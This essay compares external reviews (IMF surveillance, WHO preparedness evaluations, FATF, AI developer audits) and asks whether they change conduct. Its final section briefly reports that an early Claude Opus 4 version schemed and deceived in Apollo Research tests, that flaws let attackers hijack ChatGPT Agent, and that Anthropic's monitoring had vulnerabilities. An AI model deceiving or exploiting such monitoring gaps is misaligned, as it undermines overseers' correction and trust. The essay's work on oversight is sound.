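The IMF regularly reviews the economic policies of its member countries, which are obliged to take part. The reviewers are IMF economists, and the host country doesn't choose them. These reviews therefore had two of the safeguards that Japan's lacked, but they still missed the financial crisis that began in 2007.

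The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office works independently of the Fund's management and at arm's length from its executive board. Its *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) examined the Fund's reviews from 2004 to 2007. As late as summer 2008, the Fund's management was confident that the United States had "avoided a hard landing". The evaluators blamed "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture", a general belief that a major crisis in a large rich country was unlikely, and incomplete analytical methods. Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) quotes these passages from a press report.

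Groupthink means that people who share assumptions stop testing them. Intellectual capture resembles the regulatory capture in Japan, except that the reviewers adopt the host's ideas and need not want to please it. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the Fund's views on the United States matched those of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, even when the housing market was plainly under strain. The Fund supported the American approach to regulation, which had helped lightly regulated parts of the financial market grow. It didn't see the risks building in shadow banking, where firms lend much as banks do but escape most of the rules for banks.

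Some reviewers were also reluctant to challenge the largest members. The evaluation found that staff felt uncomfortable disagreeing with authorities in rich countries, who had better access to bank data and employed many more specialists. An economist with only part of the data on American mortgages may well defer to the Federal Reserve despite doubting its account.

The first three faults were therefore all present, though the main one seems to have been failing to see the problem. House prices were public, yet the Fund still concluded that their fall would not spread through the financial system. More independence from large members might have made staff more willing to ask for data and publish their doubts. But it would not have cured the groupthink, because economists with no ties to the American government could have believed the same theories. Colleagues with different training might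 have questioned those theories.

The evaluators had hindsight, so their explanation of the failure doesn't prove that an equally independent team would have foreseen it. They did prompt a public reply from the Fund's staff (IMF, 2011), which listed changes made since the crisis, including compulsory assessments of financial stability in the most important financial centres and reports on how trouble in one large economy could spread to others. The staff added that the larger challenge was to make sure this work led to frank discussion, "at least in private when it is not possible to do so in public". They thereby acknowledged that the Fund still expected to soften what it published about some hosts.

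### Preparedness scores and the pandemic

The World Health Organization's Joint External Evaluations offer a rare chance to compare many reviews with what happened afterwards. Since 2016, countries have used them to assess their ability to prevent, detect and respond to threats such as epidemics. The host's own experts first score the country, and then a team of outside specialists and peers from other countries visits. Together, the two groups cover 19 technical areas. In 2020, almost every country that had been evaluated faced the COVID-19 pandemic.

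Earlier studies had found that countries with higher Joint External Evaluation scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases. Then COVID-19 hit some seemingly well-prepared countries hard, and critics questioned whether the scores meant much for a pandemic. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, compared the scores with deaths from communicable diseases before the pandemic and, separately, with deaths from COVID-19. They allowed for differences between countries in age, wealth, health spending and access to care. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* makes a similar comparison for 96 countries.

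The results of such studies depend heavily on which outcome they measure. *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic* uses the cases per million people that 42 African countries reported in the first 120 days. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 infections per million. One has good laboratories and detects 400 of them, while the other detects 50. The better-prepared country then appears to have eight times as many cases because it is better at detecting infections, which is an ability the reviewers reward. Deaths are a better measure, but countries with weak health systems may fail to record many of those too.

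People also disagree about what the scores should predict. Defenders of the scores can argue that reviewers assess capacities, such as laboratories and trained staff, and can't be blamed if a government ignores its own experts or the public doesn't trust them. Critics can reply that a preparedness score is of little use if it doesn't show how a country will cope with the worst emergencies. Both arguments are reasonable, because laboratories that help stop a measles outbreak every year may achieve little in a pandemic if ministers wait a month to act on test results.

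If that is why some countries with high scores did badly, the reviewers' method missed evidence they needed, and more independence would not have supplied it. They could have gathered it by watching ministers and officials respond to a simulated outbreak. Similarly, an AI company might earn a high score for being able to shut down a misbehaving model in ten minutes, but reviewers would still need to know whether its executives would give the order on the day of an important launch.

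### Laws and pressure from peers

Reviews backed by more pressure can lead governments to change the law. In 2016 FATF rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, because criminals could hide money behind anonymous companies. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law at the start of 2021, required many companies to report their owners to the Treasury. FATF deserves some of the credit, but campaigners and law enforcement agencies had wanted such a law for years.

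Most of the progress the new law represented in 2024 was also lost in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting. FATF had identified the problem and reported it candidly, so the fault lay with the host. More independent assessors could not have stopped the Treasury. A follow-up system needs to reopen closed recommendations when a host reverses a reform.

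Governments may also act because they dislike being criticised in front of others. Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen studied this pressure in five peer reviews among states, using a survey and interviews with participants. Their article, introduced in FASoS Research's *Open access article published in 'Cooperation and Conflict'*, distinguishes between pressure from other governments and pressure from the public. They found both, but the amount of each varied between reviews. Neither the subject under review nor the international organisation in charge explained the differences.

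Placing an AI review inside a respected organisation may therefore not be enough to make governments take it seriously. However, the study measured only how participants saw the pressure, and a diplomat may remember an uncomfortable meeting even if the ministry at home changes nothing. To show an effect on safety, researchers would also have to check whether each recommendation changed the host's budget, laws and daily work.

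### Decisions by AI developers

The best-known case in AI of an outside review that may have changed a developer's decision dates from May 2025. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version. Anthropic said it had since fixed a fault in the early version.

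Apollo found a serious problem and did not soften its advice. The advice may not have changed Anthropic's decision, though, because Anthropic might have fixed the fault and released the later version without it.

The evidence that testing changed a product is stronger for the American testing body CAISI. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have used them to take control of the system during a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

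Such repairs are valuable, but they take little effort and a company has good reason to make them. The same is true of fixing the vulnerabilities that a METR employee found in Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026. The extra transcripts that METR and Redwood obtained from OpenAI helped their Hugging Face investigation, but handing them over was not a decision about a model. It would be much more impressive if a company delayed a planned model release for months because outsiders told it to.

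Developers could make such cases easier to recognise. Before a review team reports, the company could give the secretariat a sealed note of what it intends to do, such as releasing the model on 1 March without further changes. After the release, the secretariat would open the note and publish a comparison of the plan with what the company did. If the company had waited until May and rebuilt its monitoring as the reviewers advised, outsiders would have good evidence that the review changed its conduct. A company might write down a reckless plan to appear responsive later, so the secretariat should also ask for the launch schedule and the minutes of the meeting that approved it.
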